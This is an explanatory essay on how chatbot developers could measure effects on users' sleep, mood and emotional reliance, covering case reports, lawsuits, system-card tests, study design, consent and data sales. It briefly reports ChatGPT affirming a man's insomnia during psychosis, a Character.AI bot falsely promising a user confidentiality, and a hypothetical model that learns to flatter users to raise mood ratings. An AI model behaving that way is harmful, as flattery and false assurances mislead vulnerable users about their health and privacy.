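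There is little evidence for chatbots' part in that loop. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists disturbed sleep and social withdrawal among the risk factors for psychosis that chatbots may increase, partly because chatbots are always available. But six of its seven articles on psychosis were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users. The man's transcript shows that ChatGPT could have helped or harmed him. It advised him to get enough sleep, but when he reported insomnia it told him he was "just glowing from the inside out."

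More exact timing would help. If a watch showed that the man's sleep had dropped sharply two days before his conversations grew longer, the conversations couldn't have started the insomnia, though they might have prolonged it. Evidence that the conversations grew longer first would be less conclusive, because early mania might make someone talk more before it noticeably shortens his sleep.

Doctors sometimes judge whether a drug caused a symptom by stopping the drug and seeing whether the patient recovers. The man's care plan barred him from using ChatGPT, and his sleep returned to normal over two weeks in the hospital. But he was also taking an antipsychotic and a sleeping pill, receiving therapy and recovering from the drugs he had taken. Any of these could explain the improvement. Reintroducing the chatbot to see whether the insomnia came back would be a stronger test, but it would be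 dangerous for someone recovering from psychosis.

### From individual cases to rates

A case report can establish that heavy chatbot use, lost sleep and delusions occurred together, and sometimes which came first, but it can't show how often this happens. If 20 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year, then 20,000 of 100 million chatbot users would have one even if chatbots never contributed, and many of them would have been chatting in the weeks before they became ill. OpenAI's estimate of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Shah and Morrin cite, also doesn't separate cases that chatbots contributed to from those that would have occurred anyway.

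Collections of cases have the same limitation, and some count things that aren't patients. The numbered "cases" in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* include an expert commentary and a review of other research.

The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, has compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, and To Vima reports that most involve GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have been more dangerous than other models, or it may have been used more, since it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days by Wu's count. If 80% of conversations had been with GPT-4o and every model were equally risky, about 80% of the cases would involve it. Comparing the models' risks requires knowing how many people used each one, for how long and for what.

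The man in Shah and Morrin's report later gave the same prompt to a different model, which suggested that he talk to a doctor. A single trial is weak evidence of how the two models differ.

Searching psychiatric records is more systematic than waiting for doctors to publish unusual cases. Researchers can search the notes of every patient at a hospital for words such as "ChatGPT" and read the matching notes. Suppose they find 40 patients out of 20,000 whose notes link a chatbot to delusions. That is 0.2%, but if clinicians asked only one patient in ten about chatbots, the true share could be several times higher. The recorded share could also rise just because clinicians began to ask more often.

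### What families allege in court

Families have also brought lawsuits against chatbot companies. One followed the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used a Character.AI chatbot intensively for months. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, the suit alleges that the platform's design encouraged emotional dependency and lacked adequate safeguards.

Families can notice changes that usage logs don't record, such as when a teenager stops coming down to dinner or can't get up for school. But a legal complaint is one side's account, written by lawyers to persuade a court. It is also written after the outcome is known. After a death, parents may remember the evenings their child spent alone as warning signs, even if those evenings seemed ordinary at the time.

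Allegations about sleep or isolation are stronger evidence when records from the time support them. School attendance records could show when a teenager began arriving late, and messages could show when they stopped replying to friends. Courts can also order a company to hand over its logs. A lawsuit could combine a detailed record of someone's chatbot use with dated evidence of changes in their life, though only for a person who had already come to harm.

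## How developers could measure these effects

Developers decide which model each user gets and can ask users about their sleep, social contact and mood. They could therefore look for smaller changes than those described in case reports and lawsuits, earlier and in far more people. So far, developers have mostly tested how their models reply.

### What developers test now

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. Its signs of emotional reliance include an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. As OpenAI describes the test, a grading model checks whether ChatGPT's replies break the company's policy on unhealthy dependence. The test does not measure whether users' relationships, well-being or obligations have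 suffered.

OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the new model's safety and abilities, gives recent scores. In the hardest version of the tests, a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model, and the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
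| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Only the drop in the self-harm score was statistically significant. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its earlier models had handled badly, so a score of 96.1% doesn't mean that 3.9% of replies to real users encourage dependence. The company also tried the new model with real users, in what it calls online experimentation, but the result it reported was still about the model's replies. It saw no increase in undesirable ones.

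OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18, again based on replies. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, takes a similar approach. The mental health tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cover suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. The same card describes a test of the model's ability to run influence campaigns, which Anthropic calls inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. Tests of emotional reliance that use simulated users have the same weakness.

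Some developers have published data on users themselves. The most recent is Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use*, a study of about 2,000 Claude users published on December 2, 2026. Users' well-being tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI, including how intentionally they used it, than to how much they used Claude. This is an association, and people who are doing well may find it easier to use AI deliberately. Anthropic calls the study an early attempt.

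Slingshot's study of Ash and OpenAI's 2025 work with MIT also measured how users were doing. But these were one-off studies, and none compared a new model with the one it replaced.

### Chatbots that can read sleep data

Developers can already receive data from some users' wearables. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, American users on free and paid plans can connect ChatGPT to Apple Health or to Health Connect, its Android equivalent. ChatGPT can then read any data that an Oura ring, WHOOP band or Garmin watch shares with either one. In January 2026 Anthropic began offering similar connections, in beta, to Claude subscribers in the US. Other companies make connectors that bring wearable data into Claude, though Anthropic doesn't control what those tools do.

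The terms have changed quickly. In July, OpenAI promised in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) not to train its foundation models on the connected data or on any conversation that used it, whatever the user's settings. The November 19 version of its *Health Privacy Notice* still rules out training on the connected data but allows OpenAI to use those conversations to improve its models, depending on the user's settings.

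Neither company set up these connections to study its product's effects. OpenAI's notice lists purposes such as answering questions, sending updates and preventing fraud. It doesn't list research on ChatGPT's effects on users, though the company's general privacy policy also applies. Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* (2026) is broader. It allows the company to use health data "in an aggregated form" to develop, test and improve its services, which might include comparing users' average sleep under two versions of Claude. Apple requires the user's permission before an app shares Apple Health data for health research.

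Connecting a watch to ChatGPT also changes the product, because ChatGPT can then send an update when it detects a new trend in the user's data. If it tells a user that she is sleeping less, she may start going to bed earlier, and her sleep will no longer be good evidence of how the chatbot affects people who haven't connected a device. Developers would do better to collect the data through a separate app that doesn't share it with the chatbot.

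### A study a developer could run

Suppose a company wants to know whether people lose sleep when its chatbot ends replies with a question that invites them to keep talking. It could build two versions that differ only in this feature and proceed as follows:

1. Invite a random sample of adult users to join a six-month panel, in which they share data from a watch or ring and answer short surveys. Start recording at least two weeks before changing anyone's chatbot.
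2. Publish the main outcomes, the method of analysis and the size of difference that would lead the company to drop the feature.
3. Randomly assign each account to one version on all its devices, without telling the user which.
4. Collect sleep data every night and ask a few questions every week about mood, loneliness and time with other people.
5. Keep following people who stop using the chatbot.
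6. Give the data to outside researchers who are free to publish whatever they find.

Fixing the outcomes in advance matters because a panel like this produces dozens of them. If the company compared the groups on 20 unrelated outcomes and the feature affected none, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company could then report only the results that suited it.

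One small study, *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), has already combined a chatbot with wearable data and surveys. Its 60 adult participants talked to a stress-support chatbot every other day for four weeks. For half of them, the chatbot also used data from an Oura ring, which supplied about 160 measurements a day. This changed the conversations. The chatbot mentioned the ring's activity data in 72% of sessions, and 14.5% of the coping skills it suggested involved the body, compared with 5.7% in the other group.

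The study's design would not work for measuring the chatbot's effect on sleep. The researchers gave rings only to the group whose chatbot used the ring data, so they couldn't compare the two groups' sleep. They also didn't assign people at random. Each person's group depended partly on which of two flyers they answered, and one flyer advertised the chance to try a smart ring. Stress fell by 14.2% in the ring group and 3.6% in the other, but the difference was not significant.

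Studies need a way to follow people who stop using the product. If late-night chats ruin Ben's sleep and he deletes the app, a study that collects data through the app will lose the person it most needed to observe. If the study relies on ChatGPT's health connection, it could also lose his earlier data, because OpenAI deletes synced data within 30 days of a user disconnecting the source. In the Character.AI follow-up, Zhang and colleagues recruited through a survey platform instead of the product, so they could reach 108 people who had given up chatbots altogether. A developer could also keep following people who quit by paying panel members for the full six months, whether or not they keep chatting.

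### Finding a two-minute difference

Suppose that one night's sleep estimate has a standard deviation of 90 minutes across participants, including both real differences and measurement errors. If each group has 100,000 people and the company uses a single night from each, the *standard error*, the typical amount by which chance shifts the estimated difference between the groups, is:

90 × √(2 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 0.4 minutes

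If one version reduces people's sleep by two minutes on average, the study will almost certainly detect it, since two minutes is five standard errors. That average could still mean that one user in 30 lost an hour.

Few companies could recruit 200,000 people with watches, but a smaller panel can work nearly as well if each person's sleep is recorded for more nights. If lasting differences between people have a standard deviation of 60 minutes, out of a total of 90, then night-to-night changes and random errors have a standard deviation of √(90² − 60²), or about 67 minutes, because the squares of the standard deviations add.

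Averaging 14 nights reduces those 67 minutes to about 18. Subtracting each person's average for the 14 nights before the change removes the lasting differences, although the baseline adds some random variation of its own. The result varies by about 18 × √2, or 25 minutes, from person to person. With 5,000 people per group, the standard error is then:

25 × √(2 ÷ 5,000) = 0.5 minutes

### A precise wrong answer

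These calculations assume that the sensor's errors don't depend on which version people have. Suppose the closing question has no effect on sleep but changes when people chat. On one night in 20, someone who would otherwise have finished a conversation in the evening returns to it while lying awake. As with Nora's chat at 2 a.m., a phone that infers sleep from inactivity may count this as lost sleep. If it subtracts 40 minutes each time, the version with the question will appear to reduce sleep by an average of 40 ÷ 20 = 2 minutes a night.

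The table shows what studies of different sizes would probably find when the true effect is zero.

| People per group | Standard error | Range of 95% of results |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.0 min | 9.9 min lost to 5.9 min gained |
| 10,000 | 1.3 min | 4.5 min lost to 0.5 min gained |
| 100,000 | 0.4 min | 2.8 to 1.2 min lost |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 min | 2.2 to 1.8 min lost |

The smallest study would probably find nothing significant, while the largest would measure the false loss to within a quarter of a minute. Averaging removes random error because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. But the phone's error always goes in the same direction and happens more often in one group, so it creates a *bias* that stays the same size however many people take part.

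Measurement bias matters only if it differs between the groups. A watch that adds 40 minutes to everyone's sleep will still give the right difference in average sleep between users of two versions.

If the company left out nights with a late chat, the remaining nights would no longer be comparable, because the feature affects which nights have one. The company would also lose the nights when a conversation kept someone awake.

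A better solution is to check the phone's readings in part of the panel against a sensor that doesn't depend on the phone. For example, 500 people in each group could sleep on a bed sensor. If the phone's readings differ from the bed sensor's in the same way in both groups, the phone's error isn't creating the difference in sleep between the groups. If they differ more in one group, the company can subtract the extra error.

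The check has its own uncertainty, though. If the two devices' nightly disagreement has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, averaging 14 nights reduces it to 16 minutes, and the standard error of the correction is 16 × √(2 ÷ 500), or about 1 minute. Even with 100,000 people per group, the corrected result would have a standard error of about 1.1 minutes. Once the groups are large enough, the company would learn more by giving out another thousand bed sensors than by recruiting another hundred thousand users. The correction also works only if the bed sensor doesn't have the same bias.

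### Rival chatbots, updates and volunteers

Many people use several AI systems. If half of Ben's late-night conversations are with another company's chatbot, changing the developer's own chatbot may have only half the effect on him. If other users are like Ben, the study will need about four times as many people to detect the effect.

Zhao and colleagues dealt with this in their deactivation experiment by blocking other AI assistants too. A developer comparing its own versions could hardly block its competitors, and it would also want to know if a change led people to use them more. It could ask participants each week which AI systems they had used, or collect phone screen-time reports like those in the Belgian sleep study.

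Models also change faster than sleep or friendships do. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026 and replaced it in August, so a six-month trial that began in April would have covered several models. The company could keep one group on an old version, but that can mean withholding an improvement. In the test with simulated users, the model's score on self-harm rose from 85.2% in the May version to 96.7% in June. Few companies would want to defend keeping thousands of people on the May version to study their sleep.

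As a compromise, developers could randomize when people get an update. If half the panel switches in the first week of June and the other half in the last, developers can compare the two groups fairly in the weeks between, and nobody waits long. This design would miss effects that take months to appear, and it could pick up reactions to the switch itself rather than to the new version. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve when an update changes an AI companion's personality. A dip in mood in the first week might therefore be a poor guide to how people will feel once they are used to the new version.

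When the company tests a single feature, it can avoid some of this by applying every other update to both groups at once. The result is then the feature's average effect across several models, which may be more useful than a precise result for a model the company has since retired.

People who own a smart ring and will share its data with a chatbot company probably care more than most about their sleep, and they may put the phone down when they notice they are sleeping worse. Random assignment makes the comparison between versions fair among these volunteers, but the effect on everyone else could be larger.

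The developer can at least check how its volunteers differ from other users, because it has logs for everyone. If 2% of panel members regularly chat after midnight but 6% of all users do, the developer can give each late-night chatter in the panel three times the weight. The weighting helps only if the late-night chatters who volunteered resemble those who didn't. Lending rings to a random sample of users who don't own one would also help, though some would refuse.

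### Harm that disappears in an average

Suppose one version triggers a crisis in one user in 10,000, during which they sleep five hours less a night. The average loss across all users is 300 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03 minutes a night, which is far too small to detect even with 100,000 people per group. But ten people in the group using that version would have a crisis.

The company could instead count people with extreme changes, such as a week of sleeping less than four hours a night. Suppose 500 people in each group would normally have such a week. The harmful version raises the count to 510, but chance alone typically makes the two counts differ by about 32. A study of this size could reliably detect an increase of about 90 cases. Detecting an increase of ten per 100,000 would take about 8 million people per group.

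ChatGPT has enough users for a comparison that large, but the comparison would have to rely on usage logs, which can't measure sleep. For rare harms, a developer also needs to investigate individual cases. It could have a clinician contact any panel member whose sleep drops sharply, as long as the same rule applies to both groups. It could also give families a way to report problems. These cases wouldn't establish how common a harm is, but they could help the developer decide what to look for in its logs and in tests of the model's replies.

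### When a signal becomes a target

If executives judge teams by a signal, the teams have a reason to improve the signal whether or not doing so helps users. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

Suppose a company rewards its product team for improving users' sleep, which it infers from how long their phones are idle. Ten percent of users normally lie awake chatting with the company's chatbot for half an hour after midnight, and the team blocks the chatbot during those hours. If all of these users leave their phones alone instead, average recorded sleep rises by three minutes, even if everyone lies awake as long as before. In a study with a standard error of 0.4 minutes, that rise would look like strong evidence that the team had improved sleep.

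The limit might also help some people sleep, but the improved score can't show whether it did, because blocking the chatbot raises the score either way. Gentler interventions have the same problem. *Context-Aware Intelligent Chatbot Framework Leveraging Mobile Sensing* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which a chatbot suggests taking a break or preparing for sleep after the system detects more than two hours of social media use between midnight and 6 a.m. Judging such a reminder by late-night phone use would be circular, as would judging ChatGPT's break reminders by session length.

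Tests of a model's replies can also become training targets. OpenAI uses the same written guides to teach its models how to respond to emotional reliance and to track how well they do. The October 2025 version of GPT-5 followed the guide in 97% of test conversations, up from 50% for the previous version. This is good evidence that the model learned to follow the guide, but it doesn't show whether users rely on the model less. The more closely a developer trains on the guide, the weaker a high score becomes as evidence about users' reliance.

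Training a model directly on people's answers would carry a greater risk. Van Swearingen and colleagues say purpose-built mental health chatbots learn from reward signals that focus on health improvement, in addition to or instead of user satisfaction. This is a better aim than keeping people chatting. But if the reward were a user's own rating of their mood, a model could learn to raise the ratings by telling people how well they seem to be doing.

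If a target is too narrow, a real improvement in it can accompany harm that it doesn't measure. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), which proposes measures of human flourishing as success criteria for AI, warns that someone may not feel lonely in the short term while AI use reduces their contact with people and, eventually, their ability to connect with them. A developer that aimed only to lower loneliness scores could worsen this harm by making its AI a better companion.

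One safeguard is to withhold some outcome data from the people and systems that the company is judging. For example, the product team might try to reduce late-night use while outside researchers measure sleep with bed sensors and report only twice a year. If late-night use falls and sleep doesn't improve, the company will know that late-night use is no longer a good indicator of how well users sleep.

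### Asking users instead

Sensors are expensive and hard to interpret, and a company may not need them. Shimgekar and colleagues paid each participant 60 euros for four weeks. At that rate, a panel of 10,000 people would cost 600,000 euros, plus the price of the sensor rings. Ash users answered six questions in the app every two weeks, which probably took about a minute each time. A large company could ask a million people the same questions at little cost.

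Asking users questions can also give precise estimates when the sample is large. Ash users' ratings of their sleep had a standard deviation of about 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. With 100,000 answers per group, the standard error would be about 0.01 points.

Validity is the harder problem. People in the deactivation experiment knew which group they were in, which could have biased their self-reports. A randomized comparison of two similar versions avoids this weakness because most people wouldn't know which version they had. They may still misjudge their sleep by half an hour, but if the average error is the same in both groups, the measured difference between the groups will be right.

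A chatbot that constantly praises its users might change how they answer surveys, leading them to rate their lives more generously. Answers about specific events are less likely to be skewed in this way than ratings. A user's standard for a good social life may change, but they can still say how many people they saw in person yesterday. The survey should also arrive by email or in a separate app, because someone who is fond of a chatbot may not want to disappoint it.

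The people who answer a survey may also differ between the groups. If one version keeps some users up until 3 a.m. and they are too tired to respond, that version's average will look better than it should. Comparing response rates can reveal this bias when the gap is large. A watch has the advantage of recording even when its owner skips the survey.

For some outcomes, asking users is better than using sensors, regardless of cost. No sensor measures loneliness, and Van Swearingen and colleagues cite research in which people's ratings of their own sleep predicted their well-being better than objective measures of sleep duration did. If watches record two minutes less sleep a night with one version of a product, but users report sleeping just as well and feeling no more tired, the company should check the watches for bias before changing the product.

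A company could sensibly start by adding questions for users to its next gradual release, then use wearables in a smaller group where the answers suggest a problem. People can report that they slept badly, but they are bad at noticing when their bedtime shifts by five minutes a week.

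## Whether developers should measure them, and who else could

A company that surveys users to find out whether a new version of its chatbot is bad for them also learns which users are sleeping badly, and it could use that information to keep them chatting. Whether developers should measure these effects depends on what they do with the data and who else sees the results.

### The case for measuring

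Only the developer can randomly assign users to different versions of its chatbot and see everyone's usage logs. Outside researchers can block access to a chatbot, as Zhao and colleagues did, but that tests the effect of the product as a whole.

The developer is also responsible for the effects. With every update, a chatbot company does something like rewriting a book overnight for hundreds of millions of readers. A novelist can't do that, so people don't expect one to check whether a thriller kept readers up. If the company doesn't measure an update's effects, users still live with them, but nobody learns from them.

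JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, concludes from the history of social media that companies' voluntary commitments did little to prevent harm and that a lack of public data delayed action. It wants laws that force companies to disclose more, so that independent researchers can build the evidence. After OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress, Casey Newton of Platformer said he hoped for updated figures within a year that would show whether changes to the model had made the harms less common.

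A company could also use research as a reason to delay acting. JCOTS warns that scientific evidence alone can't produce timely solutions. A developer that finds its chatbot telling a man with insomnia that he is glowing from the inside out doesn't need a six-month trial before fixing the chatbot.

### The case against

Many people would object to a company inferring how they feel when they had only asked for a recipe. In the preamble to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, lawmakers also raise serious concerns about the scientific basis of systems that infer emotions, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Mood predictions perform poorly on people whose data wasn't used in training, which supports these concerns.

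A developer can measure effects without inferring anyone's mood, by surveying people who have agreed to it and averaging their answers.

Errors can also hurt people. If a company wrongly labels someone as manic, its chatbot might suddenly become guarded with her, or she might learn of the label when a relative gets a message. But this is mainly an argument against acting on predictions about individuals. If a few thousand people misreport their sleep in a survey, the average may be slightly wrong, but no one is contacted or treated differently as a result.

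The third objection, that companies will use the data to increase engagement, is harder to answer. Newton expects some companies to eventually see emotional dependence as evidence that a product is working. Social media gives some grounds for suspicion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports that a former Meta data scientist told a jury that Meta had rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default because of the company's core metrics.

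However, companies can already use their logs to increase engagement, and most measure it closely. If a developer refuses to measure well-being, its product teams will have only engagement figures to guide their decisions. Well-being data would still add a new danger, because a company that already knows from its logs when Nora chats could learn from her survey answers when she is lonely. The teams that decide when to send her a notification shouldn't be able to see those answers.

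### Averages, alerts and personal changes

These arguments apply differently to three uses of the same data. A developer can average the data to evaluate a model, use them to alert someone that a particular user may be in trouble, or change the product for that user.

A company can compare average sleep between users of two versions of a chatbot without making decisions about any individual. It doesn't have to know which users slept badly, only that, for example, users of one version slept two minutes less on average than users of the other. It can delete names early and keep the data away from the chatbot. This is the easiest use to justify, provided that people agreed to take part.

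An alert is useful only if it identifies someone. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how often alerts are right and what happens after one. If p is the chance that an alert is right, acting on it is worthwhile when:

p × benefit to someone in trouble > (1 − p) × harm to someone who isn't

With the rare conditions and imperfect detector described earlier, about one alert in 80 was right. The benefit of responding to a correct alert would have to be at least 79 times the harm of responding to a false one. Showing a helpline number might meet that threshold, since a false alarm would only puzzle the user for a few seconds. Sending the police to someone's home almost certainly wouldn't. If a user writes that she has chosen a method and a date, the alert is far more likely to be right and a stronger response makes sense, but sensor data rarely provide such clear evidence.

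A person may never find out that a product was changed for them, though such a change seems gentler than an alert. Suppose a company infers that Carla has insomnia and makes its chatbot give her shorter replies after midnight. This might help her sleep, or it might take away companionship she valued while she lay awake anyway. The company could also use the inference to time a message for the hour when she is least likely to ignore it. It could instead offer Carla an optional setting that ends chats at midnight, which would not require inferring anything about her sleep.

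### Consent and the Facebook experiment

Companies routinely compare versions of their products without asking users. The best-known dispute over this practice concerns Kramer, Guillory and Hancock's *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). For a week in January 2012, in a study of 689,003 users, Facebook showed some people fewer of their friends' positive posts in their news feeds and showed others fewer of the negative ones.

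People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote, and slightly more negative words. The largest effect in the study was 0.02 standard deviations, which would move someone ranked in the middle of a hundred people by less than one place.

The researchers took users to have given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern, saying that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal also noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US federal rules on human research.

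Defenders of such experiments argue that the outcry discourages companies from checking what their products do. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found that people often disapprove of a randomized comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. If the same holds for chatbots, a company would attract less criticism for giving an untested chatbot to all its users than for testing it on half of them first.

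This is a good defense of comparing two versions that a developer would be willing to release. It fits the Facebook study less well, because Facebook was testing whether it could shift people's emotions. Adam Kramer, one of the researchers, later wrote that the company had wanted to examine a common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out, and that it had also been concerned that friends' negativity might lead people to visit Facebook less.

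A small average effect doesn't settle whether consent was needed either, because nobody knew in advance that the effect would be small or whether it would be larger for some people. A chatbot developer could avoid the most serious objections by testing only versions it would release in good faith and asking permission before it collects data on sleep or mood. A line in the terms of service wouldn't count as asking permission, but the opt-in panel described earlier would, although it would include only volunteers.

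### What a developer owes someone it has flagged

Suppose a system flags Dev, who works nights, as possibly manic because he sends long messages at four in the morning. Before doing anything he would find hard to undo, the company should have the flag checked by someone who can consider explanations like his work schedule. It should also tell him about the flag, unless that would put someone in danger, and give him a way to correct it.

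A user who is correctly flagged needs help he can use. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Platformer in October 2025 that the company was exploring ways to connect users with mental health experts or let them message an emergency contact by pressing a button. This would probably help more people than giving them a phone number, because someone in distress would have less to do.

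Even experts don't always agree on what helps. When OpenAI asked physicians and psychologists to judge its model's replies in mental health conversations, they disagreed up to 29% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. A developer should therefore find out what happened to the people it flagged, because counting the helpline numbers it displayed won't show whether anyone called.

Telling other people about a flag is riskier. In October 2014 Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, launched Samaritans Radar, an app that scanned the tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to worrying phrases. The people who wrote the tweets had not agreed to this. Critics pointed out that a bully could use the alerts to find out when a victim was at their lowest, and the charity suspended the app nine days after its launch.

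A developer could avoid this problem for adults by letting them choose a contact in advance. It is harder to avoid for children. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls under which trained staff review signs of acute distress in a teenager's linked account and can notify the parents. Notifying them could save a life, but it could also expose a teenager whose distress is about those parents.

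Looking for people in trouble also creates an obligation to respond to them. If a study collects sleep data every night but nobody reads the data for six months, participants shouldn't be allowed to assume that someone is watching over them. The consent form should say who will look at the data, how soon, and what would lead that person to contact a participant.

The company should keep flags only as long as it needs them and never use them for advertising or pricing.

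### When the data change hands

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), users talked to the company's characters for weeks or months, and the company stored every exchange. It included those chats in what it offered for sale.

The attorneys general objected to the terms of the sale in a filing on November 23. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL CHALLENGES PLAN TO AUCTION OFF CHARACTER.AI USERS’ PRIVATE CHATS* (2026), the data covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data included conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, linked to users' profiles and to the risk scores Character.AI had given people it flagged. Under the terms proposed at the time, the buyer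 would not have had to follow the company's privacy policies or honor requests to delete data, and could have resold the data.

Users had reason to expect that their data would not be sold. Character.AI's privacy policy said that it did not sell personal information for money. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test in which a Character.AI chatbot, posing as a therapist, promised that anything the user shared would stay between them. Jones wants the court to pause the bankruptcy sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether it had a right to the data.

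Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer users' chats, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies had joined 39 states and Washington, D.C. in asking for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the first deal depended on a court order letting the chats move without users agreeing again.

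On December 2 the company announced that the same bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it denied that it was selling to a data buyer. It said user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that no accounts or data of users under 18 would be transferred. The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

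The company has a point, because a chatbot service can't continue as before if its users' histories disappear. But it could have asked users first and transferred only the accounts of people who agreed. It excluded minors, so it can separate some accounts from the rest, though probably not those of children who gave a false age.

The risk scores are the most relevant to outward signals. Character.AI presumably created them to protect people, but they ended up on a list of assets. If the company had also collected users' sleep data and loneliness scores and stored them with their accounts, those could have been for sale too. A company's promise about how it will use such data lasts only as long as the company does, unless the promise also binds a buyer.

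### When the results are bad

A company can also keep its findings to itself. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes a filing by US school districts suing Meta and other companies. The filing discusses Project Mercury, in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to internal documents quoted in the filing, people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

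The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work and dismissed the results as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee allegedly insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that staying silent would resemble tobacco companies' behavior. The filing says Meta later told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

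Meta disputes this account. In *Lawsuit* (2025), an article on LegalReader.com, Meta spokesman Andy Stone describes the study as a pilot to see whether researchers could overcome participants' expectations. He says the research stopped because the pilot failed. In his view, it showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better after leaving it. Stone also accuses the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotes. The underlying documents were not public when the allegations came out.

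Stone's argument is a reasonable criticism of the study, and it applies to the AI deactivation experiment too. But it doesn't explain why Meta couldn't publish the pilot and describe its flaws. Meta could also have used a better design, such as comparing long and short breaks, as Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues did in their experiment.

Meta cooperated in that larger experiment, so it has not buried all research of this kind. The experiment was part of a project on the 2020 US election in which outside academics had the final say over the content of the papers, but the results on mood came out only in 2025. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, judged the research rigorous in *Independence by permission* (2023). He didn't consider the arrangement a model for others, because he thought Meta had too much influence over how the work proceeded.

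A company can get the result it wants without suppressing a study. O'Connor (2026), in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, argues that it can shape the findings by controlling how researchers design the study. A small trial is an easy way to do this. One with 300 people per group and a single measurement at the end would miss a true effect of 0.10 SD about three times in four. The company could then report only correct numbers and still announce that it had found no significant harm.

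The same bias can affect what AI companies choose to release. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, a former safety research lead at OpenAI, as saying that AI companies tend to share information suggesting they have mental health effects under control. When OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress, it also announced that it had sharply reduced its model's bad replies.

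Companies have a reason to be wary of publishing. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta analyst told a Tennessee jury the company should keep its user research internal because others would misinterpret and misrepresent it. Leaked slides are easy to misread, but that is an argument for publishing the full study with its methods, which would be harder to misrepresent.

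Lawsuits give developers another reason not to measure these outcomes, because plaintiffs can use findings of harm as evidence against them. Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data* reports on a trial in which states revealed that Instagram's lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation to reduce the chief executive's "litigation exposure risk". If the law required every large developer to measure and publish the same outcomes, none would gain by avoiding such research.

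### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of health data, including data that reveal someone's mental health. To use such data, a company needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as explicit consent. Scientific research can also qualify, but only with safeguards and a basis in EU or national law. The EU's top court has ruled that the protection covers sensitive facts inferred from other data, and that it applies whether or not the information is correct. A depression score based on late-night messages would therefore probably count as health data even if it were wrong.

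The AI Act has separate rules for *emotion recognition*, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. It bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, it classes these systems as high-risk and requires that people be told about them.

According to the European Commission's guidelines, the Act's definition of emotion recognition covers inferring sadness from how someone types but not from what they write, because the words aren't biometric data. The Act's preamble says fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion, so software that detects tiredness from typing would also fall outside the definition. The GDPR could still apply to all three kinds of inference.

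The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring developers to consider these effects. Every year, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being and take steps to reduce them. They must also pay for independent audits. These duties apply only after the European Commission designates a service. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. But the law doesn't prescribe a method, so a company might try to satisfy it by testing its model's replies.

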